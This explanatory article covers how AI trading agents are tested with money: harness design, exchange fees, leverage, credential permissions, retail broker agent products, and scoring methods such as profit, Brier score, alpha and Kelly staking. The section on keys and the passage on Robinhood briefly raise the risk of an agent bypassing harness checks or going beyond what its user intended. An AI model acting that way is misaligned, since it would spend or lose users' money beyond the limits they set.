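# Measuring AI agents that trade and spend real money

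## How an AI agent is tested with money

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading a situation, calling tools (such as a web search or an exchange's order system) and acting without a person approving each step. One way to evaluate an agent is to give it an account, some tools and a goal, and then see what happens to the money, which may be real or pretend. Many of these tests take place in financial markets, but in others the agent runs a shop or does paid work.

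A model only produces text, so it trades through a harness, which is all the software around the model: the prompts, the data shown to the model, the tools, the memory, the limits and the handling of orders. The harness turns "buy 100 at 40 cents" into an order or rejects it. Profit and loss therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and a table that ranks models by profit ranks them only within a particular harness. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models traded on prediction markets, deliberately used a thin harness with a standard prompt, web search, note-taking and trading tools. Even so, the harness contained a fair amount of trading advice.

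Testing an agent in a market avoids a problem with the usual test of a language model, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Those sets end up on the web and then in training data, after which a high score may only show that the model remembers the answers. Future prices can't be in the training data. A market also makes the agent compete with other traders. The price already reflects what they believe, so an agent that merely agrees with them earns nothing after costs.

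Zhang and colleagues go further and write that account value "cannot be manipulated through prompt engineering or dataset contamination". The claim about contamination holds as long as the trading is live, but running the same agent on last year's prices brings the problem back. The claim about prompts is harder to accept, because a prompt can set how much an agent stakes and when it stays out of the market. Both change the account value without changing the model's ability to forecast.

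### An event contract bought at 40 cents

An event contract pays 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents implies roughly a 40% chance of the event. Kalshi and Polymarket run exchanges for these contracts. Each contract has a YES side and a NO side.

Suppose an agent wants to buy YES on an interest-rate cut next month. The order book, the exchange's list of standing offers, shows a best bid of 38 cents (the most anyone will pay for YES) and a best ask of 40 cents (the least anyone will take for it). The 2-cent gap is the spread. Kalshi's developer documentation explains that its data feed lists only bids because YES and NO together always pay exactly 1 dollar, so a bid of 60 cents for NO is the same as an offer to sell YES at 40 cents. If a harness passes the raw feed to the model without subtracting the NO bid from 1 dollar, the model has to work out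 the YES ask itself.

The agent buys 100 contracts at 40 cents, for $40. Then comes the fee. In a schedule on file with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, Kalshi gives the formula

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P), rounded up to the next cent,

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars. Here that makes 0.07 × 100 × 0.40 × 0.60 = $1.68. The filing is an old one, but River Markets, a vendor whose page carries trading figures up to February 2026, gives the same 7% rate for orders that fill at once. It also lists a rate about a quarter as large for orders that wait in the book until somebody takes them, which the old schedule let through free. The formula charges most at 50 cents and almost nothing near 0 or 1 dollar. InGame (2026), in a comparison of prediction-market fees, notes that most trading happens between 30 and 70 cents, the range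 where Kalshi's fees are higher.

The agent has spent $41.68. At settlement, the exchange declares the outcome and pays. If the rate cut comes, the agent receives $100, a profit of $58.32; if not, it loses the $41.68. (The old schedule has no settlement fee.) The purchase makes sense only if the true probability of a cut is above 41.68%, rather than above 40%. If the true probability is 50%, the agent's edge, meaning its expected profit after all costs, is $8.32 on the hundred contracts.

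That assumes all hundred were for sale at 40 cents. If only 60 were, and the other 40 cost 41 cents each, the agent pays $40.40 before fees. The extra 40 cents is slippage, the gap between the price an agent saw and the price at which its order filled. Delay can also cause slippage, because prices may change while a model spends several minutes on research.

### A perpetual future held at five times leverage

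A perpetual future is a contract that follows an asset's price and has no expiry date, so a position stays open until the trader or the exchange closes it. Small regular payments between buyers and sellers, called funding, keep the contract's price near the asset's. Traders usually hold these contracts with leverage, which means their exposure is larger than the money they put up.

An agent that puts up $1,000 as collateral and buys 50 units of an asset at $100 each has $5,000 of exposure, or five times leverage. A 1% rise in the price earns it $50, which is 5% of its collateral, and a 1% fall costs it the same amount. If the price falls far enough, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation.

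One might guess that it takes a 20% fall, since 20% of $5,000 is the whole $1,000. It takes less, because the exchange wants a cushion while it sells. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*, a documentation page of a crypto exchange where perpetual futures trade, puts that cushion (the maintenance margin) at half the collateral that a trader would need at the highest leverage the asset allows. For an asset with a 40-times maximum this comes to 1.25% of the position. At a price p the agent in the example has 1,000 + 50 × (p − 100) dollars left and needs 0.0125 × 50 × p. The two are equal at

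p = 4,000 / 49.375 ≈ $81.01.

For an asset with a 10-times maximum, the cushion is 5%, and the same calculation gives a liquidation price of 4,000 / 47.5 ≈ $84.21. The same bet at the same leverage is therefore liquidated after a 16% fall on this asset, compared with 19% on the other. Funding payments shift these figures a little.

At that point Hyperliquid sends orders to the order book to close the position. The trader keeps any remaining collateral, which here is about $50 if the orders fill near $81. If the account drops below two thirds of the cushion before those orders close the position, a vault belonging to the exchange's liquidation system takes over the position and its collateral. Hyperliquid uses the "mark price", a blend of prices from other exchanges and its own book, to decide when to liquidate. It warns that the mark price may differ significantly from the book price in volatile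 periods, so anyone who wants to explain a liquidation later should record both.

The two contracts test different things. If the YES contract falls from 40 cents to 5 and the rate cut then comes, its owner still collects the full dollar. An agent with the leveraged position can't wait for the price to recover. If the asset falls to $80 on Tuesday and reaches $130 by Friday, the agent loses nearly everything it put up, even if it was right about Friday. Its final balance depends on both how much it borrowed and how well it forecast, so a reader can't tell from the balance alone which of the two went wrong.

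### One trading cycle

The harness repeats a routine whatever the contract. Zhang and colleagues published their six-step routine, which ran every 15 to 45 minutes for agents that each started with $10,000. The rate-cut contract can illustrate the steps.

1. The harness fetches current prices, volumes and settlement information from the exchange.

2. It settles markets that have closed since the last cycle, works out the payouts and updates each agent's balance. The model then plans with cash it really has.

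3. It assembles the context, the text that the model will read. On Kalshi this contained the available markets with their bids, asks and settlement rules, the agent's cash and open positions, its recent gains and losses, and a "learning section" on losing patterns to avoid and winning ones to repeat. An agent that seems to learn from its mistakes may owe some of that to this section.

4. The model decides. It can search the web and keep notes from one cycle to the next. The prompt proposes an order of work: choose between holding to settlement and trading the price movement, do the research, estimate the probability, check which side wins under which conditions, compute the expected profit after fees, and pick a size. With an estimate of 50% against a cost of 41.68 cents per contract, the example passes and the model asks for 100 YES.

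5. The harness validates the order and sends it. It checks that the account can cover the cost with fees, and that no single market takes up more than 15% of the account's value, counted at what the agent paid. In a $10,000 account that caps the rate-cut position at $1,500. An order can still fail at the exchange: live agents often met a rejection because nobody stood ready to trade at their price.

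6. The harness recomputes the account and reconciles it with the exchange's records. It values open positions at the bid, the price at which the agent could sell right away. Our agent has $9,958.32 in cash and 100 contracts worth 38 cents each, so its account stands at $9,996.32. It is $3.68 down before anything has happened in the world.

To leave a position early on Kalshi, an agent sells YES by buying NO. If the agent bought YES at 40 cents and the best bid for YES has since risen to 55 cents, the ask for NO is 45 cents. The agent buys NO at that price, and the exchange pairs each NO with a YES and pays the agent 1 dollar per pair, for a profit of 15 cents before fees. Polymarket lets agents sell YES directly, with the same result.

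The model performs only step 4. A bug in any other step, such as a stale price or a payout credited twice, changes the final balance just as good or bad trading would.

### Keys that trade and keys that own

An exchange requires a credential to check that an order comes from someone with a right to the account. A credential is a password, an API key or a private key that lets its holder act on the account. In Prediction Arena, the models could not call the exchange themselves, and every order went through the harness, which could reject it. Other builders let the agent use the credential directly. The agent may then be able to bypass the harness's checks, and what it can do depends on what the credential allows.

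An API key is a credential that an exchange issues and can restrict. Kalshi describes its API key as a key ID plus a private key. The trader's software signs each request with the private key, and Kalshi checks the signature against a public key it has on file. When creating a key through the programming interface, the owner can allow trading but not transfers, and can limit the key to a single sub-account, so that it cannot move funds to another. If the owner doesn't name any permissions, the key gets full read and write access, according to Kalshi. On the derivatives platform of Kraken, another exchange, even "full access" for trading excludes withdrawals, which the owner must grant separately.

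A crypto wallet also has a "private key", and whoever can sign with it controls the wallet's assets on the blockchain. The network carries out any valid signed transfer, and normally no company can reverse it. MetaMask, which makes a widely used wallet, says an AI agent can use its agent wallet to send tokens, sign raw transactions, trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, and buy event contracts on Polymarket, among other things. Such an agent can lose money by trading badly or by sending it to the wrong address.

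Hyperliquid offers an option in between. Its *Nonces and API wallets* explains that a master account can approve a secondary wallet to sign on its behalf. (The documentation also calls these "agent wallets", but "agent" just means a delegate, which need not be an AI.) According to Chainstack's developer guide to the exchange, such a wallet can place and cancel orders and change the leverage. It cannot transfer or withdraw funds, and the master account can revoke it at any time. This is a sensible default for a trading test, but it protects against theft much better than against trading losses, because an AI agent using the wallet can still raise the leverage and lose the balance.

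### Trading agents at retail brokers

AI agents now handle real money outside research too. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents to a separate investment account. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reported that customers are responsible for every trade, including those the agent makes without asking. It also reported that FINRA, which regulates US brokers, had listed agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 supervisory report, partly because they might go beyond what the user intended.

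By late September Robinhood had a version for people who don't write code. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes a service open to all of its roughly 29 million customers, who pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English. An agent can buy $200 of Ford stock on request or run a strategy overnight. It trades from a dedicated account, and the user can limit the size of its trades or require confirmation of each one. Robinhood told Roberts that over 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents with the earlier tool, and that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 a day per account, so the count may well include requests that are not trades.

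Public, an investing app based in New York, took a different approach that same month. Grigera Naón (2026) explains in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the customer describes a strategy, Public's AI turns it into fixed rules, and the rules run as ordinary code once the customer approves them. This code can buy and sell Kalshi event contracts. Public calls this an agent, but the language model finishes its work before the first trade, so a test of the product would mostly measure the customer's idea and how well the AI translated it into rules.

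Moomoo, another trading platform, has offered agentic trading since April. Its US chief executive estimates that agents could execute about 20% of its volume by the end of the year, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. In the same story, a 19-year-old customer said he had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months with an agent that follows large options trades, helped by a single position that returned over 500%. One trade that large makes it very hard to judge the agent. The story also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which researchers asked AI models for general investment strategies. The models suggested concentrated portfolios of expensive stocks that get a lot of news coverage, and these did not appear to do better than passive benchmarks.

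## Choosing the claim and the score that tests it

The Moomoo customer who turned $3,000 into $8,000 knows that his agent made money. People usually also conclude from a profit that the agent forecasts better than the market, can turn forecasts into money, can run for weeks unattended, or would make money for other people. An agent can do any one of these and fail at the others, so a tester should decide which claim to test before choosing a score.

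To test a claim about an agent's forecasting, the tester records the agent's probabilities and the market prices at the same moments, before anyone knows the outcomes. The tester then checks over many events which came closer to what happened. The agent's final balance can't settle this, because it also depends on luck and on how much the agent bet each time.

To make money from forecasts, an agent also has to pick contracts, get orders filled, and size and exit positions. The evidence that it can do this is profit after all costs, over many separate bets, at the prices where its orders filled. A good forecasting score doesn't show this, because an agent can get one without placing an order.

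Testing whether an agent works unattended requires logs that show how long it ran, how often orders failed, whether it broke its limits, and every intervention, meaning any human act that changed what the agent could do, saw or owned. Interventions matter because an agent may owe its profit to an engineer who fixed a tool in the second week. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues report that nobody overrode individual trades, but that people monitored the runs and no agent operated for long without a human check. Their 57 days of trading are evidence that agents can trade without approval, which is a weaker claim than that they can run unattended.

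The claim that users would profit is the hardest to support. It requires results from all users, including those who gave up, measured after subscription and model costs and with the instructions that ordinary customers write. One account run by the developers is very little evidence, partly because it can't show what happens when thousands of customers run the same agent. The agent may then send similar orders for all of them at once and worsen the price they each get.

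### Edge and stake

Let p be the true probability of an event, q the price of a YES contract in dollars, and c the costs per contract. The buyer gains 1 − q − c with probability p and loses q + c otherwise, so the expected profit per contract is

edge = p(1 − q − c) − (1 − p)(q + c) = p − q − c.

For the rate-cut contract, this gives an edge of 0.50 − 0.40 − 0.0168 = 0.0832, or 8.32 cents per contract. Nobody knows the true p, so the agent uses its own estimate, and if that estimate is wrong, the calculated edge will be wrong too.

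The edge tells the agent what to buy but not how much. The standard answer is the Kelly stake, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, which is the share of the account that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose the agent puts a fraction f of its account into contracts at price q and pays no costs. A win multiplies the account by 1 − f + f/q and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Because results multiply from one bet to the next, the right quantity to maximise is the expected logarithm:

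g(f) = p ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

With costs included, q + c replaces q, so the Kelly stake on the rate cut is 0.0832/0.5832, or about 14% of the account.

Suppose an agent correctly believes an event has a 60% chance when the price is 50 cents, again without costs. The Kelly stake is 0.10/0.50 = 20% of the account. At that stake, the account grows by an average of 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020, or about 2.0% a bet in log terms. At a 50% stake, the average is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.4 ln 0.5 ≈ −0.034, so the account shrinks by about 3.4% a bet. With the same correct forecasts and exactly 60 wins in 100 bets, $10,000 becomes about $74,900 at the 20% stake and $334 at the 50% stake. Any stake above roughly 39% loses money in the long run in this example.

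The average can hide this. When a very large number of agents each stake 50%, the mean balance still grows by 10% a bet because a few extremely lucky accounts raise it, even though the typical account goes broke. A tester who runs several copies of an agent should report the median as well as the mean.

A harness may also take the staking decision away from the agent. Zhang and colleagues concede that their limit of 15% of the account per market might hold back a model that correctly estimates a 90% chance that a 60-cent contract will pay out. The Kelly stake for that bet is 75% of the account. Expected log growth is about 7% per bet at the 15% limit, compared with 23% at the Kelly stake.

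### Profit without a forecast

An agent with no forecasting skill can also make money by luck. Suppose it has $10,000 and puts $100 into each of twenty unrelated contracts at 5 cents, and the market price is exactly right, so each event has a 5% chance. A winning position pays $2,000. On average, one of the twenty wins and the agent breaks even before costs, but there is a 26% chance that at least two win, which leaves the account at $12,000 or more.

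If six such agents each buy different contracts, there is an 84% chance that at least one finishes up 20% or more, so someone who publishes only the best result will probably report a profitable agent. The recorded forecasts would help show where that profit came from. If the agent recorded 5% for every event, its forecasts matched the market's throughout, and its profit can't have come from better forecasts.

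Bets like these are common. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* examined wagers of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Of these, 14% picked the winning outcome, which the researchers considered in line with expectation for most markets. Most of these bettors lost, but a minority had a large win they could report.

### The dispute over profit as a score

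Zhang and colleagues defend profit as a measure of forecasting because an agent can only profit where the crowd is wrong. They write that buying at 99 cents and being right shows almost nothing, while buying at 20 cents and being right is evidence of a real edge. They describe the results as ground truth that "cannot be gamed or overfitted". This is reasonable for a large number of bets but not for a single one, since an uninformed buyer of fairly priced 20-cent contracts is right one time in five.

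Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, object that profit mixes forecasting with timing, position sizing and appetite for risk. They point to Prediction Arena's results, in which the same models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. Since the models were the same, something else must explain the gap. Forecasting could still account for part of it, because the agents traded mostly weather on Kalshi and chose their own markets on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues nearly concede the point when they list spreads, fees and missing counterparties as things that can confound prediction accuracy with execution quality.

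Agents in Foresight Arena therefore submit forecasts instead of trading. In each round, an agent receives about seven yes-or-no questions from busy Polymarket markets and gives a probability for each. It first publishes a cryptographic hash of its answers on a blockchain and reveals the answers only after the deadline, which prevents copying and later edits. A smart contract checks the answers against the hash, reads the outcomes from the system that settles Polymarket's own markets, and computes the scores, which anyone can recompute.

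The first score is the Brier score. If r is the agent's stated probability and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one question is (r − x)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

(r − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when r = p. That makes it a proper scoring rule: an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it believes, and no choice of stake or timing can improve it. This guarantee applies to the expected score, though. An agent that only cares about finishing first among many may still gain from exaggerating, because extreme forecasts give it more chance of an extreme result.

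The other score, Alpha, is the market's Brier score minus the agent's:

alpha = (q − x)² − (r − x)²,

averaged over questions. Here q is the mid-price, halfway between bid and ask, at the submission deadline. In the authors' example the market stands at 60%, the agent says 80% and the event happens, so alpha is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that repeats the market price gets exactly zero. In expectation alpha equals (q − p)² − (r − p)², so it is positive when the agent's forecast is closer to the truth than the price is.

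Between January and April 2026, five language models and a random-guessing agent each went through 50 rounds, or about 350 questions. The models had the same prompt and tools.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Alpha | Standard error of alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | +0.0034 | 0.0035 |
| Market price | 0.1995 | 0 | – |
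| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 |
| Random guesses | 0.3384 | −0.1390 | 0.0192 |

Three models finished ahead of the market, but by margins that chance could easily explain. Only the random agent is clearly different from the market. GLM-4.7 is a borderline case, and Grok 4.1's difference from the market is within one standard error of zero, so the paper's claim that both are systematically worse than the market is too strong.

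The alphas are tiny, but they would be worth a lot if they were real. An agent whose forecast is exactly right and 7 points away from the price has an alpha of 0.07² = 0.0049 and an edge of 7 cents a contract before costs, which would easily cover a Kalshi fee of under 2 cents. A test that can't distinguish an alpha of 0.005 from zero therefore can't distinguish a very good trading agent from a useless one.

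Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many forecasts it would take to detect a real edge. The variance of alpha on one question is 4p(1 − p)(q − r)², so the score gets noisier as the agent's forecast moves further from the market price. They assume events near 50% and forecasts 15 points from the market, and they require an 80% chance of detection at a one-sided 5% threshold. This takes about 0.139/alpha² forecasts, or roughly 350 for an alpha of 0.02, 1,400 for 0.01 and 5,600 for 0.005. The actual agents seem to have stayed closer to the market, since standard errors of 0.0036 correspond to a typical distance of about 7 points. At that distance, around 1,100 forecasts, or about 160 rounds, would be enough to detect an alpha of 0.005.

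Unlike a profit figure, the Brier score can be split into parts, including calibration error and resolution, which helps to explain where an alpha comes from. Calibration error measures how far the agent's probabilities are from how often the events happen. If the agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gave a 70% chance will happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the market on resolution and slightly worse on calibration. Gemini 3 Pro had about the same resolution as the market and was better calibrated.

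### What a user wants

One counterargument is that timing and bet size belong in the score because they are part of the agent's job. A customer who gives an agent $1,000 wants it to make money, and well-calibrated probabilities are useful only as a means to that. If the agent forecasts well but stakes half the account on each bet, the customer is right to be unhappy.

A profit is poor evidence of forecasting skill, and forecasting well is not enough to make one. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises Joshua Della Vedova's study of 222 million prediction-market trades. Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The automated traders bought earlier, on average more than eight days before the outcome, compared with about three for casual traders. They also often posted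 their own prices instead of accepting someone else's. Forecasting accuracy and quality of execution were almost unrelated.

This matters for Prediction Arena because its agents could only send orders that fill at once. Zhang and colleagues plan to add orders that wait in the order book. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026), a study of 588 million Polymarket trades, found that the successful traders were the ones who used such waiting orders. An agent without them may forecast well and still lack the most reliable way of earning money there.

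Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe the two benchmarks as complementary, and a tester can easily combine them by making the agent state a probability with every order. The tester can then calculate a Brier score for the forecasts and measure the account's profit. Both results must support any claim that the agent made money because it knew something.

They also argue that a profit test would miss agents that copy the market with some noise added. That seems wrong, because an agent that trades on noise pays the spread and the fee each time, which shrinks its account. But the account balance alone wouldn't show why the agent lost money.

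### Turning forecasts into bets by rule

Another option is to compute what the forecasts would have earned under a fixed betting rule. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) does this in Prophet Arena, a benchmark that takes its questions from Kalshi. Every model gets the same news and prices and gives its probabilities. The evaluation then bets an imaginary dollar in each market, on YES if the model's probability is at or above the price and on NO if it is below. Because the stake is always one dollar, models can't gain or lose by choosing how much to bet. Average Return is the mean payout per dollar, so 1 means breaking even.

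The paper covers 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had the best Brier score of the five models in the main comparison, 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187. It also had the best Average Return, 0.943, a loss of about 6 cents per dollar. All five models lost money. The market's own prices returned 0.899 in the same evaluation, so part of the loss probably comes from the betting rule and the prices. The paper states that frontier proprietary models consistently beat the market on return, but only two of the four in its main table do.

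The rankings also changed with the score. Of the five models, Grok 4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on return, while Claude Sonnet 4 came third on the Brier score and second on return. Yang and colleagues explain this with an example in which an event has a true probability of 60% and a price of 50 cents, forecaster A says 45%, and forecaster B says 90%. A is closer to the truth and has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.2625 against 0.33. But A's forecast is below the price, so A buys NO and loses 10 cents per contract on average, while B buys YES and gains 10 cents. The Brier score depends on the forecast's distance from the truth, whereas the return on a small bet depends on whether the forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price.

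However, B's account would shrink over time if B sized its bets by its own beliefs. An agent that believes an outcome is 90% likely, at a price of 50 cents, has a Kelly stake of 80% of its account. If the true chance is only 60%, the account would shrink by about 29% a bet in log terms. Under Prediction Arena's 15% limit, the same agent would grow by 1.9% a bet, almost the best possible rate. The limit would make a badly overconfident agent look excellent, and a reader of the leaderboard would credit the model instead of the limit.

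Yang and colleagues make a similar point about calibration by comparing two forecasters. One always says 0% or 100% and is wrong 1% of the time, which gives it a very good Brier score of 0.01. The other says 67% or 0% and is perfectly calibrated, but has a much worse score of 0.167. A trader who uses the Kelly formula to set stakes bets the whole account on the first forecaster's predictions and loses it all at the first mistake. When the second forecaster says 67% and the price is 50 cents, the trader stakes a third of the account, and the account grows. An agent that decides its own stakes therefore needs calibrated probabilities, and the tester should report calibration separately.

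Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. A forecaster who says 50% for two events with true chances of 90% and 10% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which event is more likely.

### How each score misleads

Account value is cash plus each open position's quantity times its current bid:

V = cash + Σ (quantity × bid).

Valuing open contracts at the bid is a sensible default, but the bid applies only to the number of contracts that someone wants to buy at that price. If an agent holds 5,000 contracts and the best bid is for 20, most of the valuation has no bid at that price behind it. In a market with no bids, a contract that is almost certain to pay a dollar is valued at zero. The end date matters too, because an agent with good long-dated bets may score poorly when the trial stops. Reporting the settled and unsettled parts of the score separately helps with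 this.

Win rate is the share of closed trades that made money. To break even on contracts held to settlement, an agent needs a win rate equal to its average cost per contract. An agent that wins 55% of the time therefore does very well if it pays an average of 50 cents, but loses heavily if it pays 85. On Polymarket, one model in Zhang and colleagues' study won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its account, while another won 10.5% and lost 0.09%. The first made only 18 trades, so its 71.4% must be 5 wins out of 7 or 10 out of 14. Win rates also depend on which trades are included. On Kalshi, GPT-5.2 won 48% of the positions it held to settlement and 21% of those it closed early.

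Drawdown is the fall of an account from its highest value so far to a later low, and reports usually give the largest one. It doesn't reflect gains made before the fall, so accounts with similar drawdowns can end with different losses. Two of the Kalshi accounts in Prediction Arena had maximum drawdowns of 30.9% and 30.8%. The first had been up 15.5% before it fell, and it ended 20.0% down. The second was never much above its starting balance and ended 30.8% down. Maximum drawdown can't shrink as a trial gets longer, so using it to compare a two-week run with a two-month run is unfair to the longer one.

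The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. It is meant to show whether a return was worth the risk, but it doesn't change with the size of the stake. In the example with p = 0.60 and q = 0.50, every stake gives a ratio of about 0.20 per bet (taking the risk-free rate as zero), so the agent that stakes 20% and gets rich has the same ratio as the one that stakes 50% and goes broke.

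The Sharpe ratio also overstates the performance of strategies with many small gains and a rare large loss. Suppose an agent buys one contract a day at 97 cents when the true chance of winning is 96%. It loses money on average, but has a 29% chance of winning thirty times in a row. If it does, its returns for the month are steady and positive, and its Sharpe ratio is enormous because the large loss hasn't happened yet.

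Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, mislead when people compare them across different sets of questions, because easy questions give everyone low scores. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the market in Foresight Arena with a score of 0.1945, but the same score would have been worse than the market's 0.187 in Prophet Arena. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a score of 0.096 for expert human forecasters on a third benchmark, which doesn't show that those experts were twice as good as the models.

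Subtracting the market's score removes most of this problem, but timing still matters. Yang and colleagues found that some models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market did better near the end, as traders reacted to fresh news. For this reason, they left out forecasts made within three hours of the outcome. If the agent's forecast and the market price are taken at different times, the comparison will favor whichever came later. Alpha also doesn't show whether the agent could have traded at the price used. Foresight Arena uses the mid-price, and usually nobody is offering to sell at that price.

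### What the agent should beat

The simplest baseline is an account that holds cash. It is a strong baseline for event contracts because, before fees, every dollar one trader wins comes from another, so fees leave traders as a group with a loss. On Polymarket, one of Zhang and colleagues' models made no trades and finished ahead of the five models in its cohort that traded.

For an agent that trades shares or crypto, the natural baseline is to buy the same assets at the start and hold them, because almost any agent that tends to buy will make a profit in a rising market. Boston 25 News' *Do stocks beat prediction markets?*, produced by the investment publisher The Motley Fool, gives an average return of 9.98% a year for the S&P 500 since 1928, with gains in 72 of 98 years. That is about 1.5% over 57 days, but the tester should use the assets' actual returns during the trial and account for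 any leverage the agent used.

The baseline for forecasts is the market price. Random guessing is a much weaker baseline, and beating it mainly shows that the software works. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that random guessing has an expected Brier score of one third, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

The most informative baseline is often a simple rule, written as ordinary code and given the same data, limits and order types as the agent. For event contracts, one candidate is to buy favourites, for example at 90 cents, and hold them to settlement. High-priced contracts on Kalshi earned small positive returns, while low-priced ones won far less often than their prices implied, according to research reported by Boston 25 News. If the agent can't beat this rule, the language model has added nothing to the profit.

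Human traders are the most tempting comparison for an agent and the easiest to misuse. The Motley Fool analysed about 313,000 Polymarket wallets across 210 busy markets that settled in 2025. More than 82% of the wallets lost money, so an agent that never traded would have beaten them. The stakes were mostly tiny, and the median wallet lost 16 cents, with about 95% finishing within $100 of breaking even. Among wallets that had spent at least $1,000, 73% lost money. These traders didn't pay the fees that Polymarket introduced in some categories in 2026, so an agent trading now faces somewhat higher costs.

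Other estimates of the share of traders who lose money differ. Charles Martineau, one of Akey's co-authors, says around 69% of Polymarket traders have lost money since 2022, according to The Edge Singapore. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), Martineau and two co-authors said about 40% of traders make money, which is hard to reconcile with 69% losing. The results depend on the period, the choice of markets, and whether the researchers count wallets or people, since one trader can have several wallets. Anyone who quotes a human base rate should specify all three.

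The studies agree much more closely about the winners. Akey and colleagues found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, and in The Motley Fool's sample the top 1% of winning wallets took about 85%. Many of the biggest winners act as market makers, posting offers to buy and sell and earning the spread. The bottom 95% of users placed 56% of their trades below 10 cents or above 90, compared with 28% for the top 0.1% of earners, according to the paper as quoted in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The researchers caution against reading these results as skill, and say the modest persistence of good results from month to month may come from sample selection.

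"Better than most humans" is therefore a very low bar on these markets, and "as good as the best humans" may mean as good as a fast market-making program. The useful comparison is with a group in between, people who traded the same markets in the same weeks, with similar stakes and the same kinds of orders. The tester should choose this group before seeing the results.

### The cost of running the model

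Account value normally excludes the cost of running the model. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a seven-question round of Foresight Arena costs $0.10 to $0.30 with Claude Opus 4 and $0.02 to $0.05 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These costs add up for a trading agent, which runs all day. Zhang and colleagues recorded 5,444 account snapshots for six models, one after each trading cycle, or about 900 cycles per model. If each cycle cost as much as a Foresight Arena round with Claude Opus 4, the total over 57 days would be about $90 to $270 per model.

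The model bill of $90 to $270 is 0.9 to 2.7% of a $10,000 account, compared with an average trading loss of 1.1% on Polymarket in the same trial. On a $1,000 account, the bill would be 9 to 27%, and hardly any agent could earn it back. Because the bill stays about the same whatever the account size, an agent making the same trades can be profitable for a fund but lose money for a retail customer. A test meant for users should subtract the model's cost at the account size those users have.

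## Choosing between past data, replay, paper trading and real money

After choosing a claim to test and a score, a tester still has to decide where the agent will trade. A backtest uses past market data, a replay takes the agent step by step through recorded market situations, paper trading uses pretend money at live prices, and a funded account uses real money. Each setting is slower, more expensive and harder to repeat than the one before it, but closer to what a user's agent would face.

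### What the model remembers

In a backtest, a tester can run an agent through two years of daily decisions in a few hours or days, repeat the test with another model, and include a crash that may not recur for a decade. The main error is look-ahead leakage, in which the agent gets information about the test period before it should. In an ordinary trading program, leakage comes from mistakes in the data. In a language model, it can also come from training, because the training text may cover the test period.

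Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured this memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without showing it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ordering, 0 no relation). They gave the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so those answers may have been no better than chance.

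The agents in the same study showed no clear trading advantage in a backtest of 2022, even though that recall should have helped them. Wang ran six models through the US stock markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026, sometimes with real company names and dates and sometimes with aliases. All six had training cutoffs after 2022, yet none of the 91 runs earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles explained. The test could have missed smaller gains, because a typical run needed an extra return of about 14% a year to reach significance. Still, a model that can recall an answer when asked doesn't necessarily use it when trading, and a tester who sees a profit can't tell whether the model did.

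Longer backtests make leakage worse. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) presents FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers two decades and more than 100 stocks. This coverage is a good check on developers' reports of a few favourable months, but Wang points out that models have read about those decades. *Profit Mirage* (2025), named after the backtest profits that leakage can produce, offers a benchmark for detecting leakage in financial agents and a method that uses counterfactuals to reduce it.

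### News that arrives too early

A backtest can leak future information even to a model with no memory of the period if the tester matches news to prices carelessly. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the market closes. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by calendar date lets the agent read the announcement and then buy at that day's 16:00 price.

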